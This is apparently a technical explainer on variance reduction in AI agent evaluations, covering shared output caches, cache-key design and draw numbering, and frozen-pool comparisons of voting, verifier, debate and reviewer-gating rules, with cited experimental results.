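| Base scaffold's chance of success | Different tasks for each arm | Same tasks, independent outputs | Same tasks, shared outputs |
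|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Spread as in the Beta model | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the middle case, shared outputs cut the standard error by slightly more than half compared with task pairing alone. With independent outputs, matching that precision would take about five runs per task in each arm. Before building a cache, it is therefore worth running the base scaffold several times on a sample of tasks to see how often the result changes.

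### When the correlation disappears

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) examined pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a government learns how to set taxes. Sharma compared versions with and without a universal basic income, running both on the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs. Each seed controlled the starting conditions, the random events and the learning process.

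The correlation $\rho$ between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the outcome measured. When the goal combined economic output with equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by an estimated 0.039. With pairing, the 95% confidence interval for this change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same runs as if they were independent, the interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which did not rule out an increase.

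If both versions have about the same variance, $r$ paired runs with correlation $\rho$ are as informative as $r/(1-\rho)$ independent runs. The multiplier $1/(1-\rho)$ is about 27 at the correlation of 0.963 that Sharma found for wealth inequality under the combined goal, about 3 at 0.68, and 2 at 0.5. At zero correlation it is 1, and pairing has no effect on precision. At a correlation of −0.5, 44 paired runs would be only as informative as about 29 independent ones.

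Sharma suggests that the correlations were high because the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government settled on, while the basic income only adjusted the outcome within that regime. The correlation would be weaker if the seed did not control the main source of randomness, or if the two systems used the same seed for different purposes. In a scaffold comparison, the correlation can weaken when a hosted model ignores the seed, or when the two scaffolds' prompts diverge early in a long run.

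The correlation can also be negative. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports simulations of an inventory system in which common random numbers made the results of different policies negatively correlated, which increased the variance of the difference. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, note that the technique works well with many models but provably helps only a rather limited class of systems.

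Shared outputs would produce a negative correlation only with an unusual scaffold. If the check in the 500-task example turned 30% of all runs from failures into passes and another 30% from passes into failures, the two arms would disagree on 60% of tasks with shared outputs, compared with 50% with independent ones. Few developers would keep a check that reverses most results, so the more realistic risk is that sharing brings no benefit.

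### Why the expected difference stays the same

Lower variance would be of little use if sharing also changed the quantity being measured. For the average difference, it does not, provided that each arm's own output distribution stays the same. The expected value of a difference is

$$E[A - B] = E[A] - E[B]$$

whether or not $A$ and $B$ are independent. $E[A]$ depends only on how arm $A$'s trajectories are distributed, and $E[B]$ only on arm $B$'s. Sharing changes which trajectories occur together, and this affects the covariance but neither mean.

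An arm reading shared outputs has the same trajectory distribution as it would alone. To see why, imagine that the model generated a list of independent outputs for every possible prompt before the comparison. At each step, an arm takes the next unused output listed for its current prompt. Nothing earlier in its run depended on that output, so it is a fresh draw from $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$, just as in a live run. The other arm can start again at the top of the same list, and the same argument applies to it. A cache that generates outputs only when an arm first needs them gives the same result as these lists.

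Wen (2026) shows a related result in *Fast A/B/n Testing* for policies that repeatedly choose actions and learn from rewards. Wen's method lets policies share a reward whenever their situations and actions match, while each policy keeps exactly the trajectory distribution it would have if run alone.

The condition fails if an arm reads the same output twice and treats it as two independent draws. Suppose a scaffold makes two attempts at the leap-year task with the same prompt and keeps whichever edit passes a reliable test. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, so two independent attempts succeed with probability $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. If the cache returns the same edit both times, the probability stays at 0.6, and the comparison understates the value of the second attempt by 24 percentage points. The cache therefore has to number its draws so that the second attempt gets a separate one.

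### Why win rates change

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one scaffold scores higher than the other. Unlike the average difference in scores, it depends on how often the two scaffolds succeed or fail together. For example, if two identical scaffolds each succeed with probability 0.5 on independent outputs, both succeed 25% of the time and both fail 25% of the time, so they tie in half of all comparisons and each wins a quarter. If they share the same outputs, they always tie and both win rates are zero. The expected difference in scores is zero in both cases.

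In the 500-task example, the checking scaffold wins 27% of comparisons and loses 23% when the outputs are independent, but wins 5% and loses 1% when they are shared. Excluding ties, its share of wins rises from 54% to 83%, although the scaffold itself has not improved. The 83% describes what the check does to a given answer, whereas the 54% comes from comparing two separate runs.

With three or more competitors, sharing can even change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with two prompts and three models:

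| Model | Success on first prompt | Success on second prompt | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 ranks last with independent outputs and first with coupled ones. Its average success rate is 70%, compared with 69% for model 2 and 69.5% for model 3, so the coupled ranking matches the order of the success rates here. Counting each tie as half a win gives that order under both methods, because for pass/fail scores the adjusted win rate is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(E[A]-E[B])$, which depends only on the two means.

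The adjustment offers no such guarantee when a judge compares two open-ended answers, because the result may depend on which answers the judge sees together. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o judge six versions of Llama on 500 questions from users of a chatbot site. An 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first when their outputs were independent, but only the original ranked first when they were coupled. Coupling also made ties between these two 24% more common. Researchers who report win rates from a judge should therefore state whether the competitors shared their randomness or outputs.

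## How a shared output cache works

The argument about expected differences imagined a list of independent outputs for every possible prompt. An output cache builds these lists as the arms need them. It sits between the scaffolds and the model and handles every model call from either arm:

```
at the start of a run (arm, task, repeat):
    used = {}                  # draws taken in this run, per key

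for each request (model, messages, tools, settings):
    text = serialise(model, messages, tools, settings)
    key  = hash(text, task, repeat)
    lock key
        i = used.get(key, 0) + 1
        if store contains (key, i):
            output = store[key, i]
            source = "hit"
        else:
            output = call_model(model, messages, tools, settings)
            store[key, i] = output, text, reported model version, time
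            source = "miss"
        used[key] = i
    unlock key
    log arm, task, repeat, key, i, source
    return output
```

The draw index `i` numbers the outputs that one run receives for the same request. Each run starts its own count, but all arms read from the same store, so the first time any arm sends a given request in a given repeat, it gets draw 1. A hit returns a stored output, and a miss triggers a live call.

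Serialising turns the request into a single string. Two programs may hold the same settings in different orders, so the cache must put them in a fixed order before comparing them. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator writes the request as JSON, a text format for structured data, with the field names sorted. It then computes a SHA-256 hash of the text, a short fingerprint that in practice differs whenever the text does.

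### What the key has to contain

The key should include everything that affects the distribution of the output, plus the numbers that keep separate draws apart. Each omission causes a different error:

| Part of the key | Error if the key omits it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A second model, or a newer version, receives the first one's outputs |
| Full messages, as sent | Arms with different prompts receive the same output, which hides the effect of the wording |
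| Tool definitions | An arm with an extra tool receives outputs that the model wrote without knowing about the tool |
| Sampling settings | An arm with a higher output limit receives answers cut off at the lower limit |
| Task and repeat number | Later repeats copy the first, so the scaffold looks perfectly consistent |
| Draw index | A retry receives the same output that has just failed |

A tutorial for DSPy, a framework for writing programs around language models, includes an example in which the cache key contains only the messages. The program asks GPT-4o mini a question and then asks GPT-4.1 mini the same question, but the second call returns GPT-4o mini's stored answer. DSPy's default key prevents this by including every request argument except credentials. A key that includes the model's name can still return a different version's answer if the name is an alias. UK AISI, the institute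 behind Inspect, warns that a name such as gpt-5.5 may refer to different versions over time, and recommends a dated name such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23.

A key can also contain too much. If it includes the arm's name or a random message number, the arms never share outputs. No error message appears, and the comparison runs on independent outputs at full price. Inspect has had two such bugs. It used to mark messages that came from the cache, which changed the key of the next request, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026). A later release removed an internal message identifier from the key because it had broken caching, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI.

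Prompts that contain timestamps or random identifiers will not repeat, as NVIDIA notes in the documentation for another response cache. The safest remedy is to give both scaffolds a fixed date and predictable names for temporary files. Deleting the timestamp from the cache key but not from the prompt would produce hits, but the scaffold would then receive an output that the model wrote for a different prompt.

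Approximate matching has this problem on a larger scale. Suppose a new instruction in the system prompt raises the success rate from 50% to 54%, and an approximate cache treats the old and new prompts as equivalent on three quarters of the tasks. On those tasks, the new arm receives outputs for the old prompt and succeeds 50% of the time, so the expected measured gain is 1 point instead of 4. The shared outputs also reduce the noise, which makes the wrong estimate look precise. When an exact cache misses a harmless match, it only leads to an extra model call.

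Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a stricter key for multi-step work. Each step $v$ has the key

$$k_v = h(\sigma_v, x_v, \{k_u\})$$

where $h$ is a hash function, $\sigma_v$ is the step's specification, $x_v$ is a hash of its inputs and the $k_u$ are the keys of the steps directly before it. In a workflow of retrieval, analysis and synthesis, a new synthesis instruction changes only the last key, while a new source document changes the keys of all the steps that depend on it. Rosen and Rosen tested this on a health-policy memo by updating an unrelated document about staff recruitment. Their system kept the memo unchanged in all three runs, and two ordinary agent loops rewrote it every time. Only their system received the map of which documents depended on which, so the result mostly confirms that the keys work as designed.

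Such a lineage key is stricter than a single model call needs, because the distribution of the output depends only on the request. If two scaffolds reach the same request by different routes, a lineage key would stop them from sharing a cached output. It is better suited to steps that read files or other state outside the prompt, such as running a project's tests.

### Why the draws need numbers

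Suppose the first three stored edits for the leap-year prompt are wrong, right and wrong. One arm makes a single attempt, while the other makes up to three with the same prompt and keeps the first edit that passes a reliable test.

| Attempt | One stored answer per prompt | Numbered draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw 1, wrong | Draw 1, wrong |
| 2 | Draw 1, wrong | Draw 2, right |
| 3 | Draw 1, wrong | Not needed |

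If the cache stores one answer per prompt, both arms fail on every run, but if it stores numbered draws, only the single-attempt arm fails. If the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt before retrying, the second request has a different key and gets its own output under either design.

Numbering all the calls in a run and replaying them in order fails when the arms make different numbers of calls. In the next example, arm B adds a separate check after finding the bug. The check finds no problem and leaves the main history unchanged, so the later prompts in both arms are identical.

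| Request | Call number in arm A | Call number in arm B | Draw index in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the bug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check the location | – | 2 | 1 (arm B only) |
| Write the edit | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Finish | 3 | 4 | 1 |

If the cache looks up outputs by call number alone, arm B's check receives arm A's edit. If the key combines the prompt with the call number, arm B gets correct outputs but shares only the first one with arm A. If each request has its own count, arm B shares three of its four outputs. The placebo vaccine in the epidemic simulation caused the same kind of shift by using up an extra random number.

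### Mnimi and Cache Saver

Two published systems implement numbered draws. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes Mnimi, which stores a sequence of independent outputs for each prompt and lets programmers choose between two kinds of model reference for reading it. A Repeatable reference starts from the beginning of the sequence at every call, while an Independent reference continues from where the last call stopped.

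In the Mnimi example, the prompt asks for a number between 1 and 1000, and the stored outputs are 131 and 561. A Repeatable reference returns 131 whenever the program asks for one number. An Independent reference returns 131 and 561 when the program first asks for two numbers. When the program asks for two more, the model generates 452 and 980, and Mnimi adds them to the stored sequence.

Programmers can also layer the references. In a guessing game, one user might have to repeat the same guess within a round but guess independently in the next round. Programmers can get this behavior by putting a Repeatable layer for each round on top of an Independent layer for the whole game. With another Repeatable layer on disk, they can replay the whole program exactly.

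Dai and colleagues tested Mnimi on SpecFix, a program that repairs ambiguous descriptions of programming problems. SpecFix scores each description by generating a set of programs and tests from it. The programs and tests should stay the same each time SpecFix scores that description, so they come from a Repeatable reference. When a repair fails to improve the score, SpecFix needs a new output for the next attempt, so repairs come from an Independent reference.

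The test covered 100 programming problems with GPT-4.1 mini at temperature 1.0. The first run generated 20 programs and 10 tests per description, cost $1.10 and filled the cache. Rerunning it from the cache cost nothing. Dai and colleagues then increased one of the two sample sizes at a time:

| Programs and tests per description | Cost without cache | Cost with cache | Model time without cache | Model time with cache |
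|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | $1.68 | $0.84 | 2,345 s | 868 s |
| 20 and 20 | $1.36 | $0.11 | 2,235 s | 94 s |

Each figure comes from one run, but the mechanism explains the savings, because the program calls the model only for outputs not yet in the cache. In a scaffold comparison, a new arm would likewise need model calls only for its cache misses.

*Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) organises the draws by namespace, a label that a program attaches to its requests. The cache never returns the same draw twice within a namespace, but every namespace starts from the beginning of the same list. If a program has taken three draws for a prompt in one namespace and then requests four in another, it receives the three stored outputs and one new one.

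Potamitis and colleagues designed the shared cache to compare search strategies. A breadth-first search looks at all the next steps from a position before going deeper, and a depth-first search follows one path as far as it can. Each search needs independent suggestions from the model to discover different branches. But for a fair comparison, both should receive the same suggestions when they reach the same position.

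If every repeat of a run has its own namespace, each starts again at draw 1 and reuses the same outputs. If all of an arm's repeats share one namespace, their draws are independent, but different arms can start the same repeat at different draws. For example, if a retry arm uses draws 1 and 2 of a prompt in its first run and a single-attempt arm uses only draw 1, the retry arm starts its second run at draw 3 and the single-attempt arm starts at draw 2. Using a separate store for each repeat, or adding a repeat number to the key, solves both problems.

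In tests of five reasoning methods with GPT-4.1 Nano, the share of duplicate prompts varied widely, from 91% for RAP, which searches a tree of possible steps, to only 26% for ReAct, which uses a plain loop like many coding scaffolds. Similar arms also shared more outputs. Cache Saver cut costs by a factor of about 6 for tuning one method's settings, about 2.5 for comparing variants of a method, and about 2 for comparing different methods. The tasks included short puzzles in which the same position often recurs, so coding agents with long, growing histories would probably share less.

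### Repeats in Inspect and DSPy

In Inspect, each repeat of a task is an epoch, and the cache key includes the epoch number by default. Ten epochs therefore produce ten separate sets of outputs, and a second arm can read the matching set for each epoch. Setting `per_epoch=False` removes the epoch number from the key, so later epochs can reuse the first epoch's outputs. This saves money when testing a grader, but it makes the repeats useless for measuring randomness.

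The cache key that UK AISI documents has no draw index to distinguish identical requests within an epoch, so a scaffold that sends the same request twice in one epoch gets the same output twice. If a scaffold like Agentless requested its 20 candidate repairs in separate, identical calls, it would receive 20 copies of one repair, and its majority vote would have only one distinct candidate. Inspect's `scopes` option adds named values to the key, so a scaffold could use it to supply a draw index.

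DSPy caches outputs in memory and on disk by default, so running the same program ten times to measure its variation could return ten copies of the first result. According to DSPy's cheatsheet, the program has to pass a new `rollout_id` and use a temperature above zero to get a new output. DSPy caches that output too, so the `rollout_id` can serve as a sample index.

### Dependence between runs

Each output from a cache can have the right distribution while the outputs as a group do not. Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, shows how this can mislead a training method. The method runs an agent several times on the same task and rescales each run's reward $r_i$ using the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

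$$\frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Actions from runs with above-average rewards then become more likely.

In Gupta's example, the agent chooses between two tools with equal probability. Tool A always earns 0.9. Tool B earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8, so training should favour A. With independent tool results and groups of 64 runs, the expected update for B is −0.079, which correctly makes B less likely. If the cache draws one result from B and reuses it for every run in the group that calls B, the expected update is +0.298, which makes B more likely.

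Sharing has this effect because each group now contains at most two different rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them and keeps only its direction. B narrowly beats A in 80% of groups and loses badly in 20%, but both gaps count equally, so the expected update is proportional to $0.8 - 0.2$ and favors B even though B earns less on average. Without the division, the expected update is −0.025 whether or not the runs share a result.

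Gupta computed these values exactly and did not train a model. The example is deliberately simple, and the method favours B even with independent results when groups have 16 runs or fewer. Gupta also confirmed that existing software can produce this kind of sharing. In TVCache, a cache for tool results, 32 scripted runs executed only two tool calls. Adding a draw identifier to the tool's arguments restored all 32 calls. However, TVCache is designed for tools that give the same result every time in the same state, so the test breaks its stated conditions.

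A scaffold comparison has a similar weakness if repeats of the same arm share outputs. The average score is still correct, but the repeats are no longer independent. Suppose ten repeats of a task have a correlation of 0.5 because they share some outputs, and each score has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their mean is $0.55\sigma^2$. An analyst who treats the repeats as independent would estimate it at about $0.05\sigma^2$, because sharing outputs also brings the repeats' scores closer together. The true standard error would be more than three times the reported one. Different arms should therefore share outputs, but repeats of the same arm should not.

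### Parallel calls and errors

If two arms request the same missing draw at the same moment, a cache without locks may send both requests to the model. Each arm then receives a different output, and one output overwrites the other in the store. Cache Saver prevents this with a lock on each key, so the second arm waits and reads the first arm's output. Mnimi does not yet coordinate parallel access, which Dai and colleagues list as future work.

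Parallel requests within one run can also arrive in a different order each time. This matters if the scaffold treats the candidates differently, for example by testing the first one and stopping if it passes. Cache Saver sorts the requests in each batch by a fixed identifier, but this guarantees the order only if all the waiting requests fit in one batch. Assigning the draw index when the scaffold creates each request avoids the problem.

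A cache should not store a timeout or a rate-limit message as a model output, or every later arm will fail at the same point. The pseudocode above therefore assumes that `call_model` retries such failures without advancing the draw index. *Response Cache*, a documentation page for the evaluation software lmms-eval, describes a check that also keeps empty responses out of the cache. This protects against some faults, but an empty response can be a genuine model output.

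Discarding some of the model's complete responses can favour the arm that runs second. Suppose a scaffold succeeds on 50% of tasks, and 5% of its outputs are empty and count as failures. If the cache passes an empty output to the first arm without storing it, an identical second arm gets a new draw on those tasks and succeeds on half of them, which raises its expected score to 52.5%. The cache should therefore store every complete response, including refusals, empty answers and badly formatted ones.

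### Model updates and expiry

A provider may update a model after the first arm has filled the cache. The second arm then receives the old version's outputs on hits and the new version's on misses. Because the misses occur where the scaffolds differ, the effect of the update would look like an effect of the scaffold. Using a dated model name reduces this risk, as does alternating between the arms task by task instead of running one arm weeks after the other.

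Expiry can cause the same problem. By default, Inspect deletes or ignores stored outputs after one week, so an arm that starts after that makes new calls without warning. Users can turn expiry off, but according to UK AISI's changelog, some evaluations with that setting still used the one-week limit until a fix in October 2026.

### Checking whether an output was fresh

The log should record which outputs came from the cache, since prompts and outputs alone don't show this. Inspect's record of each model call has a field, listed in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, that distinguishes a cache read from a cache write. DSPy indicates a cache hit less directly, by leaving the token usage empty. The log should also hold a copy of each request as the scaffold sent it. Until another fix in October 2026, an agent that edited an old message could change Inspect's log of earlier calls.

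A developer can test the whole system with little compute by running the same scaffold as both arms. If the tools behave identically, the second arm should have no misses and the same score on every task. The first miss points to a timestamp, a random identifier or a tool result that changed. But this test cannot detect a cache key that omits something important, because such a key also produces hits. To catch that, the developer can change one setting at a time, such as the temperature or a tool description, and check that each change causes a miss.

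Fresh calls can show whether the stored outputs still represent the model. NVIDIA's response cache has a `bypass_rate` setting that reruns a sample of the calls it could have answered from storage. The new text will usually differ from the stored text even if the stored outputs are still representative, so the comparison has to allow for ordinary randomness.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, a study of how agents use stored experience, make this correction with two calls in each condition. Applied to a cache, the method takes two stored and two fresh outputs for each request and extracts the chosen action from each. It then subtracts the average disagreement within the two pairs from the average disagreement between them. If the stored and fresh actions have probabilities $p_a$ and $q_a$, the expected result is

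$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

which is zero only when the distributions are the same. If an update raised the chance of a correct leap-year edit from 60% to 80%, the result would be 0.04, and it would take about 400 similar requests to make this twice its standard error. Grading the edits and comparing success rates would need only about 40 stored and 40 fresh outputs. But success rates would miss an update that helped on some requests and did equal harm on others, which the disagreement measure could still detect.

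## Comparing decision rules on a frozen set of outputs

Two arms can share every output if they differ only in what they do with finished outputs, such as how they choose one answer from several. For each task, a researcher generates one set of candidate outputs, called a frozen pool, and gives it unchanged to every arm. A developer could use a frozen pool to compare Agentless, which takes a majority vote over its candidate repairs, with a version that picks a repair by running tests.

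### The protocol

A frozen-pool comparison has five steps:

1. Generate. For each task, draw a fixed number of independent outputs at the settings the agent will use in practice.
2. Freeze. Save the outputs in a fixed order, including refusals and badly formatted ones, and never replace any of them.
3. Remove the answer labels. Make a copy for the decision rules without the reference answers, the grades or anything else that reveals which candidate is correct.
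4. Select. Run every rule on this copy and record which candidate it picks. Settle the treatment of ties and unreadable answers beforehand.
5. Score. Restore the labels, grade the recorded choices and compare the arms task by task.

The third step matters because a stored record may hold a candidate's grade next to its text, where a judge model could read it. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) automate this step with a program that removes the correctness fields before any rule runs and restores them only after the rule has selected a candidate.

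### A pool of four answers

Suppose a model answers a question four times, giving A, A, B and C, and B is correct. A majority vote returns A and fails. A random choice among the four outputs succeeds 25% of the time.

A verifier is a model or program that checks candidates. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.1, independently for each distinct answer. The rule selects the accepted answer with the most votes and breaks ties in favor of the earlier one. If the verifier accepts nothing, the rule uses the majority vote. It returns B whenever the verifier accepts B, which is correct, and rejects A, which is wrong. This has probability $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

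The best possible rule, often called the oracle, uses the correct answer to pick B. No deployed agent could do this, but it sets the upper limit for every other rule.

Another four outputs could have been quite different. If the model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the success rates are:

| Rule | On the pool A, A, B, C | Averaged over all pools of four |
|---|---|---|
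| Majority vote | 0% | 20% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Verifier | 72% | 53% |
| Best possible choice | 100% | 68% |

Even the best possible choice fails in 32% of pools, because B is absent with probability $0.75^4$ and no rule can choose a missing answer. The table also shows that the result from one pool can be far from the average. The verifier leads the vote by 72 percentage points on this pool, but by 33 on average.

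Sharing the pool makes the comparison more precise. The difference between the verifier and the vote has a variance of 0.41 with separate pools and 0.23 with a shared one, so separate pools would require about 1.8 times as many tasks like this one for the same precision.

Even when the pool is frozen, a language model verifier can change its verdicts from one run to the next. Here it would pick B in some runs and A or C in others. To measure its average performance on a pool, a researcher has to repeat its calls and give each repeat its own draw index. A verifier written as deterministic code avoids this problem.

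### Voting and verification on the same samples

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, compared selection rules on GSM8K (school maths), MATH-500 (competition maths) and JEEBench (engineering entrance exams). Small open models answered each problem four times at temperature 0.7, and every rule used the same four saved samples.

Their main method is a structured check by a stronger model, used only when the samples disagree. The checker sees the distinct answers without their vote counts. For each solution, it lists the facts from the problem that the solution relies on and the conditions its method requires, then gives a verdict. A solution can replace the majority answer only if it passes every check. In a free-form version, the same checker reasons without a set structure before picking an answer. Universal Self-Consistency,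 an older method, has the original model pick the most consistent of its own samples.

The table gives each rule's accuracy relative to the majority vote, in percentage points:

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | about +6 | about +12 | about +18 |
| Free-form check by a stronger model | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Structured check by a stronger model | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
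| Universal Self-Consistency | +0.9 | +0.4 | −1.9 |
| Structured check by the original model | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

Across 2,918 cases, the stronger model's structured check corrected 148 wrong majority answers and spoiled only 4 right ones. The original model made the results worse with the same prompt, candidates and decision rule, so the improvement came from changing the model that did the checking. The structured format did not help, since free-form checking by the stronger model did better on all three sets.

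Some of the problems are altered benchmark questions that the checker had helped to validate, so it had already solved every one of these. On the unaltered questions alone, the structured check still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. It also used more computation than voting. The extra was 44%, 83% and 100% of the computation used to generate the four samples, so a comparison with equal computation would have to let voting use more samples.

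Agrawal and colleagues also derive how reliable a verifier must be before it should overrule a vote. Let $\rho(v)$ be the odds that an answer with $v$ votes is correct, and let $\Lambda$ be the verifier's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its rate for wrong ones. An accepted answer with $v_c$ votes should replace a majority answer with $v_m$ votes only if

$$\Lambda > \frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}$$

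For example, if answers with two votes are correct 60% of the time and answers with one vote 20% of the time, their odds of being correct are 1.5 and 0.25, so $\Lambda$ must exceed $1.5/0.25 = 6$. The verifier in the four-answer example meets this threshold, with $\Lambda = 0.8/0.1 = 8$. If it accepted 40% of wrong answers, $\Lambda$ would be only 2, and the vote would be more reliable. Models that check their own work tend to accept too many wrong answers. In the experiment, they judged their own solutions sound roughly ten times as often as the independent checker did.

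### Selecting an answer or solving the question anew

A strong verifier might ignore the candidate answers, solve the problem itself and pick the candidate that matches. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the ability to select from the ability to solve, using questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B produced eight candidate answers per question. Each verifier received frames from the video and answered twice, once with the candidates and once without them. The Selection Increment is the difference in accuracy between the two.

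| Verifier and benchmark | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Verifier with candidates | Selection Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V, Video-Holmes | 58.9% | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Video-Holmes | 58.9% | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, TempCompass | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% | −1.1 |

The weak Phi-3.5-V gained the most from the candidates, but a simple vote would have beaten it by 7 points. Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 8 points but would have done slightly better without seeing any candidates. Someone deploying that system could skip the eight samples and use Muse Spark's own answer. A frozen-pool comparison with a model as verifier should therefore also report how well the verifier performs without the candidates.

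Some verifiers also gave answers that were not in the pool, in up to about 13% of cases for a weak one. If the grader counts such answers as successful selections, a verifier can score higher than the best possible choice from the pool. *Selecting or Solving?* therefore includes a stricter score that credits only answers from the pool. The figures above use the looser, conventional score. Under the strict score, the largest lead over the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

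On Video-Holmes, at least one of the eight candidates was correct 78.8% of the time, about 20 points above the vote's accuracy. Doubling the pool raised this figure to 82.5% but left the vote at 59.0%. A better rule should not be expected to recover the whole gap, because a larger pool also contains more lucky guesses. For example, four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time.

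Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, measured this effect in a system where a helper agent sends background information to a receiver agent that answers multiple-choice questions. They replaced the real messages with changes that carried no information about the answer, such as reordering the options or using a message written for another question. After they matched the number of changed answers, the best possible choice still produced a median of 76% of the gain it produced with real messages.

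### Questions with several correct answers

Voting can also fail when a question has more than one correct answer, because the correct votes split. Suppose 60% of outputs are correct but divide evenly among four answers, while the other 40% all give the same wrong one. Each correct answer gets 15% of the votes, so the wrong answer wins more reliably as the pool grows.

Vaidya and colleagues compared decision rules on questions about cause and effect, such as which variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of a treatment. Their verifier is a program that scores each candidate answer by running six checks against a graph of the causal relations, then picks the one with the highest score. On 126 questions with several valid answers, it chose a valid one 42.1% of the time. Voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), an LLM judge and the model's own confidence stayed near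 30% on the same pools of candidates. Among 576 pools with at least one valid candidate, an invalid answer got the most votes in 226. The program chose a valid answer in 69% of those 226 pools.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because the program's validity check is also this benchmark's grading criterion, so the verifier isn't independent of the grader even without the answer labels. Vaidya and colleagues also report an advantage when the model had to build the graph from a text description. This is stronger evidence that the method would help in practice, because the program checked candidates against the model's graph while the grader used the true one.

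### Voting and debate

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A vote then decides the final answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote. They compared debates of two, three and five rounds with a vote on the initial answers, using five agents and seven benchmarks.

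| Method, average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate format | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from an arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate format that did best overall scored 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six benchmarks. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2 points without the arithmetic test.

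This comparison is close to a frozen-pool design but may not be one. Choi and colleagues define voting as a debate with zero rounds, so both methods could start from the same stored answers. They report using the same questions for every method but do not say whether the runs reused the same first-round responses. If each run generated its own, part of each gap comes from chance differences between the first rounds. Reusing the same responses would remove those differences and show how many correct majorities the debate overturned and how many wrong ones it corrected. The later rounds would still need new model calls, because their prompts include the first-round answers.

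Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, an agent has a weight $\alpha^{(k)}$ for each answer $k$ and gives that answer with probability $\alpha^{(k)}/\sum_j \alpha^{(j)}$. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. Suppose all five agents start with a weight of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is correct with probability 0.6. On average, an agent hears three correct answers and two wrong ones, and its expected probability of being correct becomes

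$$\frac{3+3}{5+5} = 0.6$$

A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is a martingale. Individual runs drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but the average across runs stays the same. The conclusion assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. If agents can recognise a good argument, debate can raise accuracy, and Choi and colleagues did raise accuracy by giving correct answers more influence.

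### Rules for review and admission

A frozen output can also be a reviewer's report. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) studied a system in which one agent proposes one of seven options and a second agent reviews the proposal. The system should choose the option with the best overall result among those that satisfy a protected constraint. The reviewer's recommendation always takes effect under the broad rule, but under the gated rule it takes effect only if the report correctly shows that the proposal breaks the constraint and the replacement does not. Ali applied both rules to the same report, so any difference in outcome comes from the rule.

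Ali tested two kinds of task, 96 of each, with three types of proposal. The table shows the rate at which the gated rule reached the best option minus the rate for the broad rule, in percentage points.

| Tasks and model | Proposal already best | Proposal breaks the constraint | Proposal allowed but not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy choice, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy choice, Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
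| Project portfolios, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Project portfolios, Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The signs in the first and last columns follow from the rules, because the gate never changes a proposal that satisfies the constraint. The experiment was needed to find the sizes, which depend on how often the reviewer spoils good proposals or improves mediocre ones. The better rule depends on the mix of proposals. For portfolios with Mistral, the gate trails by 15.6 points when the three types are equally common. If 80% of proposals were already best and 20% were allowed but not best, it would lead by $0.8 \times 40.6 - 0.2 \times 87.5 \approx 15$ points.

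Ali also changed the reviewer's instructions by adding explicit options to retain, replace or escalate. On proposals that were already best, this raised Qwen's success under the broad rule by 81.3 points and lowered Mistral's by 10.4. The reviewer wrote new reports for the new prompt, so these figures combine a change in the reviewer's text with a change in how the system uses it.

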